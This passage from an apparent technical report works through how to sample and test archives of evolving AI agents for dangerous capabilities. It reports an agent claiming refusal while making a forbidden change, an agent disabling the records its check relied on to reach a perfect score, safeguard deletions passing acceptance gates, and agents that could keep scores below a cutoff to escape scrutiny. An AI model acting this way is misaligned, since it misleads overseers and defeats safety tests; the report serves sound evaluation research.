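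No model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. On a task that required a board's approval before the agent made a change, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. A single run would therefore miss the problem 84% of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only 32 runs, and Khurdi's 95% interval is 5% to 33%. The auditor would need about 55 runs if the true rate were at the low end of that interval and 8 if it were at the high end.

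AgentRelBench measures damage rather than capability, and editing the wrong records is weak evidence that an agent could carry out an attack. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so their damage rates cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The same arithmetic still applies to capability tests. If a hazardous agent completes a dangerous task in 16% of its runs, one run has a sensitivity of 0.16.

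The study also shows how a grader can miss what happened. Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so anyone grading the transcripts would have recorded those runs as safe refusals. The task's built-in checks also scored 19 of 39 damaging runs across seven models as successes, because they covered only the fields that the goal mentioned. In a capability test, the equivalent precaution is to check whether the exploit worked on the target machine instead of relying on the agent's account.

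### Sensitivity in the detection formula

A hazardous agent is in the sample with probability n/N, and the test then flags it with probability s. It therefore escapes with probability 1 − sn/N. If tests of different agents err independently, the chance of flagging at least one of K hazardous agents is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − sn/N)^K.

This is the formula for a perfect test with n replaced by sn, so 250 tests with a sensitivity of 0.16 detect about as much as 40 perfect tests. The table applies the formula to 250 tests of the 5,000 agents in the running example.

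| Hazardous agents | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 87% | 72% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 55% |

Low sensitivity also makes a clean result less informative. After 250 clean tests with s = 0.16, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the archive contains fewer than about 370 hazardous agents, or 7.5% of the total. With a perfect test, the limit was 58 agents.

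The tester seldom knows the sensitivity, s. Estimating it requires known hazardous agents, which may be rare or differ from those in the archive. Sensitivity also varies between agents. An agent that needs 30 million tokens to complete a task has a sensitivity of zero under a 10-million-token cap, however many times the tester runs it.

### More agents or more runs

Suppose each run of a hazardous agent succeeds with probability p, independently of its other runs. Preparing an agent for testing costs c0, and each run costs c1. A test with r runs then has a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − p)^r and costs c0 + c1 r. A fixed budget pays for a number of agents that is inversely proportional to this cost, so the expected number of hazardous agents found is proportional to

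(1 − (1 − p)^r) / (c0 + c1 r).

The best number of runs is the r that makes this ratio largest.

If set-up is free, one run per agent is best. A second run of the same agent helps only if the first failed to reveal the hazard, so it adds p(1 − p) to the chance of detection, whereas a first run of a new agent adds p. Suppose that p is 0.16 and that the running example's $500,000 buys 5,000 runs at $100 each, with no set-up cost. If the archive holds a single hazardous agent, running every agent once has a 16% chance of finding it. Running 625 agents eight times each has a 9% chance, and running 277 agents 18 times each has a 5% chance.

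The more it costs to set up an agent, the more runs it should get. Another run is worthwhile as long as it adds more detection per dollar than the test has averaged so far, including set-up. If set-up costs as much as ten runs and p is 0.16, each agent should get eight runs. The table shows the effect on the $500,000 budget, assuming that a run costs $100, set-up costs $1,000 and the archive contains 50 hazardous agents.

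| Runs per agent | Cost per agent | Agents tested | Sensitivity | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | 454 | 16% | 52% |
| 8 | $1,800 | 277 | 75% | 88% |
| 18 | $2,800 | 178 | 96% | 82% |

The exact number matters little, because anything from 6 to 11 runs comes within about 3% of the best ratio. A wrong guess about p matters more, because with the same costs, the best number of runs is 3 if p is 0.5 and 17 if p is 0.05.

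Set-up may take little work when all the agents in an archive share one interface, because the tester can build the environment once and reuse it. It takes much more work when each agent needs individual attention. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that finding the best an agent can do requires working around incidental failures, such as a tool that breaks for reasons unrelated to the task. People can do this by hand for a small sample of tasks but not for hundreds.

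The return on repeated runs can fall quickly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B. They found 771 prompts that produced at least one unsafe response when they sampled five responses per prompt, and 1,554 when they sampled 150, so thirty times the effort roughly doubled the number of discoveries. For Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe responses much less often, the number rose from 84 to 290. Repetition therefore helped proportionally more where failures were rarer, as the formula predicts for a low p, but testing many prompts a few times each still found far more failures per response.

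The tester must also decide how long each run should be. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with up to ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ten short runs solved 61% of tasks and one long run solved 42%. Splitting the token budget helped much less when agents had to work step by step in a persistent environment. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was about 3 points, and ten runs overtook one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but these also require step-by-step work in a persistent environment, which suggests making each run long enough before adding more runs.

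One way to choose the run length is to minimise Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI and Irregular's tests on difficult tasks, this figure fell as the budget per run grew, because more attempts succeeded, and later rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. When set-up is free, testers who use the budget with the lowest cost per success also find the largest number of hazardous agents per dollar. However, the figure is an average over the tasks and models tested, and a hazardous agent that succeeds only in much longer runs would still go undetected.

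All of this concerns finding hazardous agents in an archive. Clearing one particular agent, such as the one an operator plans to deploy, requires testing that agent itself. If a hazardous agent would succeed in 16% of runs, clearing this one with 95% confidence takes 18 runs without a success, whatever the set-up cost. Those 18 runs are only weak evidence against a 1% success rate, which takes 299 such runs to rule out at the same confidence.

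### Estimating success rates too low to observe

When an agent never completes a dangerous task in testing, the tester may still want to know whether its success rate is one in 100 or one in 100,000. Finding out by repeating the task takes many runs, because an agent with a success rate of one in 1,000 needs 1,000 runs on average to succeed once. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods that need fewer runs.

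The milestone method divides the task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The tester starts the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it completes that step, and multiplies the rates. If an agent completes each of three steps 10% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.1%. Thirty runs at each step would produce about three successes, so 90 short runs could replace thousands of complete ones.

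The expert best-of-N method is for tasks where the agent cannot get past a step. The agent produces N possible next actions, and the tester sorts them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate is lower when the expert has to look further down the list.

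Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on tasks that agents sometimes completed, so they could measure the true success rate directly. They tested the milestone method on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. Its estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. The method consistently underestimated the success rate when they judged complete runs by the final answer alone, and the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven tasks. Agents had reached the answer by routes that the milestones did not allow for, even though the tasks had been chosen because their steps depended heavily on one another.

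Expert best-of-N did worse. Its estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true rates. This is because the factor 1/(i(i + 1)) is at most 1/2, even when the agent's most likely action is right and almost any other would also have worked. Over ten such easy steps, the estimate would be no higher than one in 1,024 for an agent that might nearly always succeed. Both errors make a hazardous agent look safer than it is.

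Højmark and colleagues suggested trying weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physical simulation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied it to text. The method starts many responses at once and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. It pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare outcome. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some in large ones, so that promising groups get more continuations. Each group keeps the same total weight, split equally among its members. The estimated probability of the rare outcome is the total weight of the final responses that show it.

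This estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, but with poor groups it varies widely from run to run. In a test with a small story-writing model, where the rare outcome had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping used the model's internal activity early in the response and a toxicity score later. It needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling.

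Liu and colleagues tested single text responses, not agents. To use the method on an agent, a tester would have to copy the entire environment partway through a run and judge which unfinished attempts looked promising. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation, also for language-model outputs. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still at a very early stage.

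In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails every run at every milestone. They ask how many attempts it could make in the real world before its chance of completing the task became too high. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose it passes each of k milestones with a small probability p. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, it needs only k successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which is usually much higher.

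They applied this to a task from the 2024 DeepMind study in which two Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. For each model, these results support 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1% within 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but within only 10 if it keeps its progress. An attempt is one try at one milestone. In both cases, when successes are very rare, the most efficient plan divides the test runs equally among the milestones. The result also assumes that there is no other route to the goal, an assumption that did not hold in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

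### False alarms and confirmation tests

A test can also flag an agent that is not hazardous. The agent may have guessed an answer, found a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or produced a plausible plan that the grader wrongly accepted. Even a low false-alarm rate causes difficulty when hazardous agents are rare. If π is the prevalence and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged agents that are hazardous is

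πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 0.1% of the 5,000 agents are hazardous, which is five agents, and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Testing every agent would flag about four of the hazardous agents and 50 of the others, so only about 7% of the flagged agents would be hazardous. The budget covers only 250 tests, which would produce an average of about 2.7 flags, 2.5 of them false. Even if no agents were hazardous, a single round of 250 tests would produce at least one flag 92% of the time.

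A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic when a language model does the grading. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human rater on 200 responses. The judge caught 76% of the responses that the rater considered unsafe, and 81% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. These figures imply it flagged about 16% of the acceptable responses. Automatic checks of whether a program ran or a file changed should do better if they check the right things.

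The usual remedy is to test every flagged agent again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of those in the first, it would flag about 3.2 of the four hazardous agents again, but only 0.5 of the other 50. The hazardous share of flagged agents rises from 7% to 86%, while overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 64%. But independence is a strong assumption. If an agent passed the first test by reading a solution file, it will probably pass an identical second test the same way and be wrongly flagged again.

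Requiring a second success also increases the chance of missing a hazardous agent that succeeds only some of the time. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two runs, to exclude lucky results. An agent with a 16% success rate has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only an 18% chance of succeeding at least twice. If it succeeds once, a single repeat will still fail 84% of the time, so a failed repeat is weak evidence that the first success was a mistake.

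Examining the successful run avoids much of this loss. Someone can read the log, check the final state of the target machine and look for shortcuts in the environment. If the success was genuine, the agent does not need to repeat it. With two or three flags in 250 tests, these checks cost little. Even complete retests at $2,000 each would cost about $5,400, or 1% of the budget.

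## Testing elites, frontier members or new insertions

Random sampling treats all 5,000 agents alike, although the tester usually knows each one's score, behavior and arrival time. The tester can use this information to concentrate on the elites (the highest scorers), the frontier members (the agents that behave least like the others) or the new insertions (the latest arrivals). No published experiment seems to compare these choices on an archive of agents with known dangerous capabilities. The case for each relies on calculation and on assumptions, some of which researchers have examined in small agent searches.

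### Three groups that overlap

An elite is an agent with one of the highest scores on the search objective, either in the whole archive or in its niche, a group of similar agents. The niche definition comes from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which describes the MAP-Elites algorithm. MAP-Elites divides the space of possible behaviours into cells and searches for the best performer in each. If an archive keeps only these best performers, every member is a niche elite, so testing all niche elites means testing the whole archive.

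A frontier member has few similar agents near it, whatever its score. The usual measure of this is novelty, the average distance from an agent to its nearest neighbours. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) defines it as

ρ(x) = (d1 + d2 + … + dk) / k,

where d1 to dk are the distances between the behaviour of agent x and that of its k nearest neighbours. A new insertion is an agent that the search has just added, such as one of the latest 200 in the running example.

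The invented archive below has eight agents. Behaviour is the number of commands an agent runs per task, and the niches are under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or more. Novelty is based on each agent's two nearest neighbours. The overall elites are the two highest scorers, the frontier members are the two agents with the highest novelty, and the new insertions are the two agents from generation 4.

| Agent | Generation | Search score | Security score | Commands per task | Novelty | Groups |
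|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 3 | none |
| B | 2 | 35 | 60 | 12 | 2 | niche elite |
| C | 2 | 30 | 55 | 14 | 3 | none |
| D | 3 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 2.5 | overall elite, niche elite |
| E | 3 | 45 | 70 | 28 | 2 | none |
| F | 3 | 15 | 40 | 60 | 23.5 | frontier member |
| G | 4 | 48 | 65 | 27 | 1.5 | new insertion |
| H | 4 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 16 | overall elite, niche elite, frontier member, new insertion |

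Agent H belongs to every group, so every rule would select it. F has the lowest score and the most unusual behaviour, and testing only elites would miss it. Membership can also change while the agent stays the same. If the search added several agents that run about 60 commands per task, F would no longer be a frontier member.

In this field, "frontier" can also mean the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are the search score and the security score, D, E, G and H are on it. F is not, because every other agent beats it on both scores. E is on the Pareto frontier although it behaves much like D and G.

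*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) measured a Pareto frontier in a small population of coding agents. One agent produced working code on 75.0% of tasks and secure code on 60.7%, while another managed 71.4% and 64.3%, so neither was better on both measures. A tester who used "frontier" in this sense would select agents with good scores, which is closer to testing elites than to testing unusual behaviour.

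Niches need not describe behaviour either. *RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the best version of an agent system for each category of edit, such as changing the instructions of two agents at once. In the paper's illustration, the current version scores 4.2 out of 5, and the archive also keeps one that scores 4.1 because it is the best in its category. The tester should therefore check whether the niches are related to the danger before testing their elites.

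### The case for elites

Testing elites makes sense if danger rises with the search score. The relation doesn't have to be strong. In the running example, a random sample of 250 has a 5% chance of including a single hazardous agent, so testing the top 250 is better whenever the chance that the agent is among them exceeds 5%. Suppose each of the top 250 is r times as likely to be the hazardous one as each of the other 4,750. The chance that the top group contains it is then

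250r / (250r + 4,750) = r / (r + 19).

This is 10% if r is 2, 21% if r is 5 and 34% if r is 10. Even a weak relation favours testing the elites, but the tester would still miss the hazardous agent about two times in three even with a tenfold difference in risk.

Elites may also be easier to detect, since an agent that is good at long tasks is more likely to complete a dangerous one before it runs out of tokens. If the test had a sensitivity of 0.8 for a hazardous elite and 0.4 for any other hazardous agent, testing the top 250 would beat random sampling once the chance that the hazardous agent was among them exceeded 2.6%.

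The evidence that danger rises with score is mixed. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had revised themselves with their original versions. The evolved agents completed 47.2% of ordinary tasks, up from 35.7%, and failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while the originals failed none. This probably overstates the effect, because the 720 tests seem to be ones in which a failure could be attributed to evolution. Across all the candidate tests, the originals failed in 833 of 3,435 attempts (24%) and the evolved agents in 1,105 (32%). Safety failures still rose with task performance, but they measure propensity, not dangerous capability. *SEABench* also compared agents before and after evolution rather than high and low scorers in one archive.

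Yu and colleagues' results show a weaker relation, with the search score at best a rough guide to a property the search did not select for. When a search selected only for working code, the code's security rose by 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.6 on the other for tasks used in the search, but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar tasks. Each set had only 28 or 30 tasks, so each change amounts to one or two tasks.

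Higher scorers can also lack abilities that their ancestors had. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 searches and gave the starting and final agents from each search eight attempts at every task. Every final agent solved some tasks that its starting agent never solved, but failed all eight attempts at others that its starting agent had solved at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points although the agent lost ten of 97 tasks. Some of this turnover is luck, since an agent that rarely solves a task may fail all eight attempts. But if dangerous abilities come and go in the same way, finding none in the best agent does not show that its ancestors, which may still be in the archive, lack them too.

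Low scorers also matter because they can have much better descendants. Zhang and colleagues found this in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where low-scoring agents stay eligible as parents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues compare scores with the average of the archive's best three agents, so weak agents become less likely parents as the archive improves, but all of them remain eligible. A dangerous ability could therefore arise in a low scorer and spread through its descendants, and a tester who examined only elites would miss it until it reached one of them.

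High-scoring agents are not reliably the best parents. For each of four pools of four agents, Wang and colleagues had every agent produce three children by the same process. They then checked how often existing score-based selection rules would have picked the parent whose children improved most. The rules did so 56% to 60% of the time on coding tasks but only 9% to 18% on banking customer-service tasks, where a random choice would have succeeded 25% of the time. Four pools are little evidence, but they suggest that how well scores identify good parents depends on the kind of task.

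Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they changed the tasks halfway through a search. Keeping an archive of random versions led to a final score of 4.18 on the new tasks, compared with 3.98 for keeping the best version in each category. The random archive lost more on the old tasks, 0.31 points compared with 0.15. Both experiments concern which agents to build on, not which to test for danger.

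#### A high score that hid a fault

An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a search in which the highest score was misleading. A language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result, as if it had used the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran 150 iterations looking for an agent that would not do this. They scored each agent on three tasks with an automatic check, and hid the checking code from the agents.

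One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by disabling the record-keeping that the check relied on, rather than solving the problem. It had been instructed to leave the record-keeping alone. Another agent scored only 1.67 but had made some real progress. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see the checking code.

This is one case, but it weakens the link between score and capability. If some top-ranked agents have learned to game the score, some tests on elites will go to agents that are no more capable than the rest. Those agents still deserve attention, but tampering with a check is evidence of propensity, so it calls for a different test.

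Random noise also makes the ranking less reliable. Most agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were scored on 60 tasks or fewer. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so chance largely determines which agents near the cutoff make the top 250.

#### Deployment and repeated tests

The other argument for testing elites is that operators copy and deploy them. If an operator plans to deploy three agents, this justifies testing those three thoroughly before deployment, but not the top 250. The deployed agent may not be the top scorer. Yu and colleagues scored agents on function and security, then selected the agent whose lower score was highest from all those the search had evaluated, including those it had since replaced. The tester needs to know the rule for choosing which agent to deploy, because an ordinary ranking may not include that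 agent.

Testing the current elites every week can also waste most of the budget. Ten tests a week for 25 weeks make 250 tests, but these cover only ten agents if the top ten never changes. If five newcomers enter the top ten each week, the tests cover 130 agents, or 2.6% of the archive. Repeating the test does raise sensitivity for the agents tested, from 16% with one test to 99% with 25 independent tests. But if a single hazardous agent is equally likely to be anywhere in the archive, testing the same ten agents 25 times has a 0.2% chance of finding it, compared with 0.8% for testing 250 different agents once each.

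### The case for frontier members

If testing finds no dangerous capabilities in one agent, that is some evidence that agents that behave like it also lack them. The tester therefore knows least about agents that behave unlike any tested so far, which is the argument for testing the frontier.

Suppose the archive consists of 49 clusters of 100 nearly identical agents and 100 isolated agents, and that in each cluster either all the agents are hazardous or none are. A random sample of 250 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one agent from any given cluster, but only a 5% chance of including any given isolated agent, so it would miss about 95 of the isolated agents. Testing one agent from each cluster and all the isolated agents would cover the whole archive with only 149 tests.

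This advantage depends on how hazards arise. If each isolated agent is as likely to be hazardous as each whole cluster, the frontier holds about two thirds of the risk, though it makes up only 2% of the archive. If every agent is equally likely to be the only hazardous one, the frontier holds 2% of the risk, and testing it is no better than testing at random. Frontier testing therefore relies on dangerous abilities coming with new kinds of behaviour. That assumption can fail after a single edit, because adding a tool might make an agent dangerous while it still behaves exactly like its neighbours on the tasks used to measure similarity.

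The choice of distance measure matters as much as the choice of rule. Comparing source code is easy and takes almost no compute, but when Yu and colleagues tested it on 31 variants of a coding agent (465 pairs), the distance in code had almost no correlation with the distance in scores (0.03). Some pairs with a code distance of zero had very different scores. Rewording a long prompt changes much of the text but may not affect behaviour, while a small change to a rule can affect it greatly. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing the sequences of tools that agents use or the sets of tasks that they pass. The search already records these when it scores agents, so a tester could use them with little extra work.

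Even a behavioural measure can select the wrong agents. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that searches for novelty can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. For example, if a tester measured the length of an agent's log messages along with its use of the network, the most isolated agents might be unusual only in the length of their logs. Agents can also be unusual because of how they fail. An agent that repeats one command until its tokens run out is far from its neighbours, but a $2,000 test of it is unlikely to reveal anything.

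### The case for new insertions

Every hazardous agent in an archive was new at some point, so a perfect test of each agent on arrival would find every one that was already hazardous, whatever its score or behaviour. Of the premises behind the three rules, the one for testing new insertions needs the least evidence. It assumes that an agent is already hazardous when it enters, but an agent can become hazardous later if it stores memories or its operator replaces its underlying language model.

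The budget in the running example is too small to test every new agent. Ten tests a week cover 5% of the 200 new agents, and a random sample of 250 at the end would also cover 5%. If the tester picks the ten at random, each agent has the same chance of being tested under both plans, but testing at entry happens earlier, which can shorten the detection delay.

Testing at entry would also usually fail to catch a hazardous agent before it had descendants. Suppose an agent develops a dangerous ability and passes it to 19 descendants in later weeks. Entry tests have a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the 20, but only a 5% chance of reaching the first. Even if the first agent is tested, the tester can prevent descendants only if the search waits for the result before using that agent as a parent. Otherwise, the agent may have children before a long test finishes.

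Some entry tests also go to agents that the search later deletes. Suppose the search tests 250 of 5,000 agents at entry, then deletes half of the 5,000 at random. About 125 of the tested agents would remain, which is 5% of the 2,500 survivors. Testing a random sample of 250 survivors instead would cover 10%, making it twice as good for finding hazards in the final archive. But the later sample can't find a hazardous agent that someone copied or that had children before the search deleted it.

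Running cheap checks first avoids some of this waste. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, discards new agents that can no longer edit code, and a full test should come after a check like this. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) goes further and runs its more expensive security test only on new agents that keep at least 80% of the starting agent's successes on each required measure of usefulness. This saves money if the search then discards the agents that fall short. If an archive keeps them as possible parents, however, none of them will have had a security test.

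An operator could also reduce the number of entrants by raising the standard for admission, but a stricter standard can exclude the best candidate. When Wang and colleagues required higher average success and limited losses on tasks the current agent already solved, the number of pools that retained the best candidate fell from 15 to 6 out of 16.

### What checks against a parent can miss

Many searches already check new agents at entry. An acceptance gate compares a new agent with its parent on a batch of tasks and usually keeps the new agent only if it scores higher. Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied how such gates affect written safeguards, the rules in an agent's instructions that should stop it from doing harm. They ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules in two simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant could find and misuse another user's login details, and in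 the other, it could delete data still in use.

Each agent started with four safeguards. In 393 of the loops, every generation included a proposal to delete one safeguard, and the researchers recorded whether the gate accepted the change. In the remaining 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. The researchers also measured how often the agent did harm with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards, and called a combination protected if the harm rate was at most 5%.

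With the main model, either of two safeguard rules was enough on its own to keep the misuse of login details within the 5% limit. Deleting one when both were present, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion, had almost no visible effect because the other still blocked the harm. When a deletion left the agent protected, the new version caused harm that its parent avoided in 1.6% of paired runs, compared with 42.2% when the deletion left the agent unprotected.

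A small safety audit at entry has little chance of noticing a masked deletion. The harm rate of a protected agent is at most 5%, so four independent comparisons with its parent reveal new harm with a probability of at most

1 − 0.95^4 = 19%.

At the measured rate of 1.6%, the probability is about 6%. If the added harm is only 0.8%, the auditor needs about 200 paired runs for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − 0.992^200 = 0.80. At $10 per run, the average in AISI and Irregular's cyber tests, running both agents 200 times would cost $4,000, twice the price of a full test in the running example.

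In the loops with login details, a gate that accepted any higher score approved 48% of proposed safeguard deletions, and five of its six loops ended unprotected. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement approved 4%, and all six of its loops stayed protected. But the stricter gate failed when the safeguards made the agent less successful at its work, because deleting them then brought a real improvement. Larger batches made that improvement easier to confirm. At one level of performance loss, all six loops with 20 tasks per batch stayed protected, while all six with 40 lost their protection.

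Auditing harm directly stopped agents from becoming unprotected but did not preserve their spare safeguards. With 120 runs per audit, none of six loops ended unprotected, but five were only one deletion away. The loss of spare safeguards mattered when the researchers moved agents that were still protected to a weaker model, which relied on different rules. Agents from gates without a significance test misused login details in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the gate with a significance test. With two stronger models, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

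Comparing each agent only with its parent can miss a gradual decline in safety because the baseline changes with each generation. Suppose the harm rate starts at zero and rises by 0.8 percentage points in each of 25 generations, reaching 20%. A four-task comparison has about a 3% chance of detecting any one step, so all 25 comparisons would miss the increase 45% of the time. Comparing the last agent with the first on only 20 tasks would detect it 99% of the time.

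Overlapping safeguards cause a further difficulty because the harm rate can stay near zero until the last effective safeguard disappears. Until then, even a comparison with the first agent shows no change. To address this, So and colleagues tried a gate that removed each remaining safeguard in turn and accepted a new agent only if it stayed protected every time. No loop under this gate ended unprotected. However, in a version of the data-deletion task where the safeguards were costly, the accepted agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks was 35 percentage points lower.

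These experiments cover two environments, mostly with planted deletions, and they measure harmful behaviour rather than dangerous capability, but something similar could happen with capability. If an attack requires four tools and a lineage acquires them one at a time, the first three additions may leave the success rate at zero, so each of those agents would look no more dangerous than its parent. The fourth would make the attack possible, and a tester who had stopped watching the lineage after three clean results would miss it. Comparing every agent with a fixed threshold prevents the standard from drifting, but the tester must still choose the right agent to test.

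### Random selection in the worst case

The arguments for testing elites and frontier members rely on assumptions about where dangerous agents are likely to be, which random selection doesn't need. If a rule tests 250 different agents out of 5,000, the average chance of being tested is 5%. The agent least likely to be tested can't have a higher chance than that, and its chance equals 5% only if every agent has the same chance. Equal-chance sampling therefore gives the highest chance of testing a dangerous agent in the worst case, where that agent is the one the rule is least likely to test.

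Any fixed rule for choosing 250 agents gives the other 4,750 no chance of being tested. If the only hazardous agent has a middling score and ordinary behaviour, a tester who selects elites or frontier members will miss it every time. This matters most when someone can influence the selection. A developer trying to avoid scrutiny could keep an agent's score just below the cut-off, and an agent that recognised the scoring tasks could do so itself. Neither could avoid a random draw if the tester kept it secret and made it after the list of agents was final.

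Random selection also supports conclusions about untested agents, such as the limit of 58 hazardous agents after 250 clean results. Clean results for the top 250 agents show only that those agents passed. Extending the results to the other agents requires an assumption, such as that dangerous agents always score high, and the evidence from agent searches does not support an assumption that strong.

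Still, the worst case may be unlikely, and a 5% chance is poor protection against a single hazardous agent. If the tester has good reason to think that elites are several times as dangerous as other agents, giving every agent an equal chance of being tested ignores that knowledge. Equal sampling accepts worse odds if the belief is right in exchange for some chance of success if it is wrong.

### Dividing the budget

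A tester can divide the budget between the rules. *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that evolves agents for database queries, does something similar when it scores capability. In each normal round, it tests the previous winner, the newest agent and one of the two best remaining agents, chosen at random. Each round adds only one agent, so every new agent can be tested. The other two places go to top performers, so an agent with a poor first result may never be tested again.

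In the running example, the 250 tests could be split into 125 for randomly chosen new insertions, 75 for the highest scorers and 50 for the most isolated agents. The random tests run at five a week, and the other 125 are run on the final archive. The table compares this plan with using all 250 tests on top scorers or on random insertions. It assumes a perfect test, one hazardous agent and no overlap between the top 250 scorers and the 50 most isolated agents. The detection columns cover one case in which each of the top 250 scorers is five times as likely to be hazardous as any other agent, and another in which the hazardous agent is equally likely to be any agent outside the top 250.

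| Allocation of 250 tests | Detection if top scorers are five times as likely | Detection if the agent is outside the top 250 | Lowest chance of a test for any agent | Most hazardous agents after clean results (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 250 scorers | 21% | 0% | 0% | no useful limit |
| 10 random insertions a week | 5% | 5% | 5% | 58 |
| Mixed | 9% | 3.5% | 2.5% | about 117 |

The mixed plan never does best in this table. When the score is a good guide, it finds the hazardous agent more often than random selection does, but less than half as often as the elite rule. When the score is not a good guide, it does better than the elite rule but worse than random selection. It also tests all of the 75 highest scorers, which include the agents that the operator is most likely to deploy.

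Testing elites and frontier members leaves fewer random tests, which weakens the conclusion about the whole archive. Only the 125 random tests support the limit in the last column, which is about twice as high as it would be with 250. If ten hazardous agents are scattered among those with ordinary scores and behaviour, the chance of finding at least one falls from 40% to 22%. The tester must record why each agent was selected, because counting the elites and frontier members as random would make the archive look safer than the evidence allows.

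The best way to divide the tests depends on the operator's plans and on what the tester can measure. An operator who will deploy a few top scorers and delete everything else can use most of the tests on those few. If the operator plans to publish the entire archive, every agent in it matters and the random part should be larger. The frontier part is worth including only if the tester has a measure of behaviour that plausibly relates to the danger. If the tester has nothing better than code distance, those 50 tests would be more useful in the random part. A tester who can estimate each agent's risk can also weight the chance of selection by it, but keeping that chance above zero for every agent preserves some protection if the estimates are wrong.

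## Using cheap screens and predicted risk to choose agents

Scores, behaviour and arrival times are by-products of the search, and none of them measures danger. A tester can get more direct evidence from a screen, a cheaper and less accurate test that helps to decide which agents get the full test. A statistical model trained on earlier test results can also estimate each agent's risk. With either method, the tester can examine agents that seem riskier at a higher rate while still testing some of the others.

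Most experiments with these methods used them to choose situations or questions for testing a single system, so using them to choose agents from an archive is an extrapolation. The figures for the running example are calculations rather than measurements.

### Testing groups at different rates

Stratified sampling divides the archive into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If the tester draws m of the N agents in a group, each has a chance π = m/N of a full test. This chance can differ widely between groups, but every group needs some tests, because a group with none could contain any number of undetected hazardous agents.

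Suppose each of 500 agents has a 1% chance of being hazardous, and each of the other 4,500 has a 0.01% chance. To find as many hazardous agents as possible, the tester should run all 250 tests on the high-risk group, which would find 2.5 on average. Estimating how many hazardous agents the archive contains requires a different split. The usual rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group tests in proportion to N × S, where N is the number of agents in the group and S is the standard deviation of their results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains this rule using the variance of the estimate. Each group adds a term proportional to N²S²/n to the variance, where n is the group's number of tests, so one more test reduces the variance by an amount proportional to N²S²/(n(n + 1)). Giving each new test to the group where it reduces the variance most leads to roughly the Neyman allocation.

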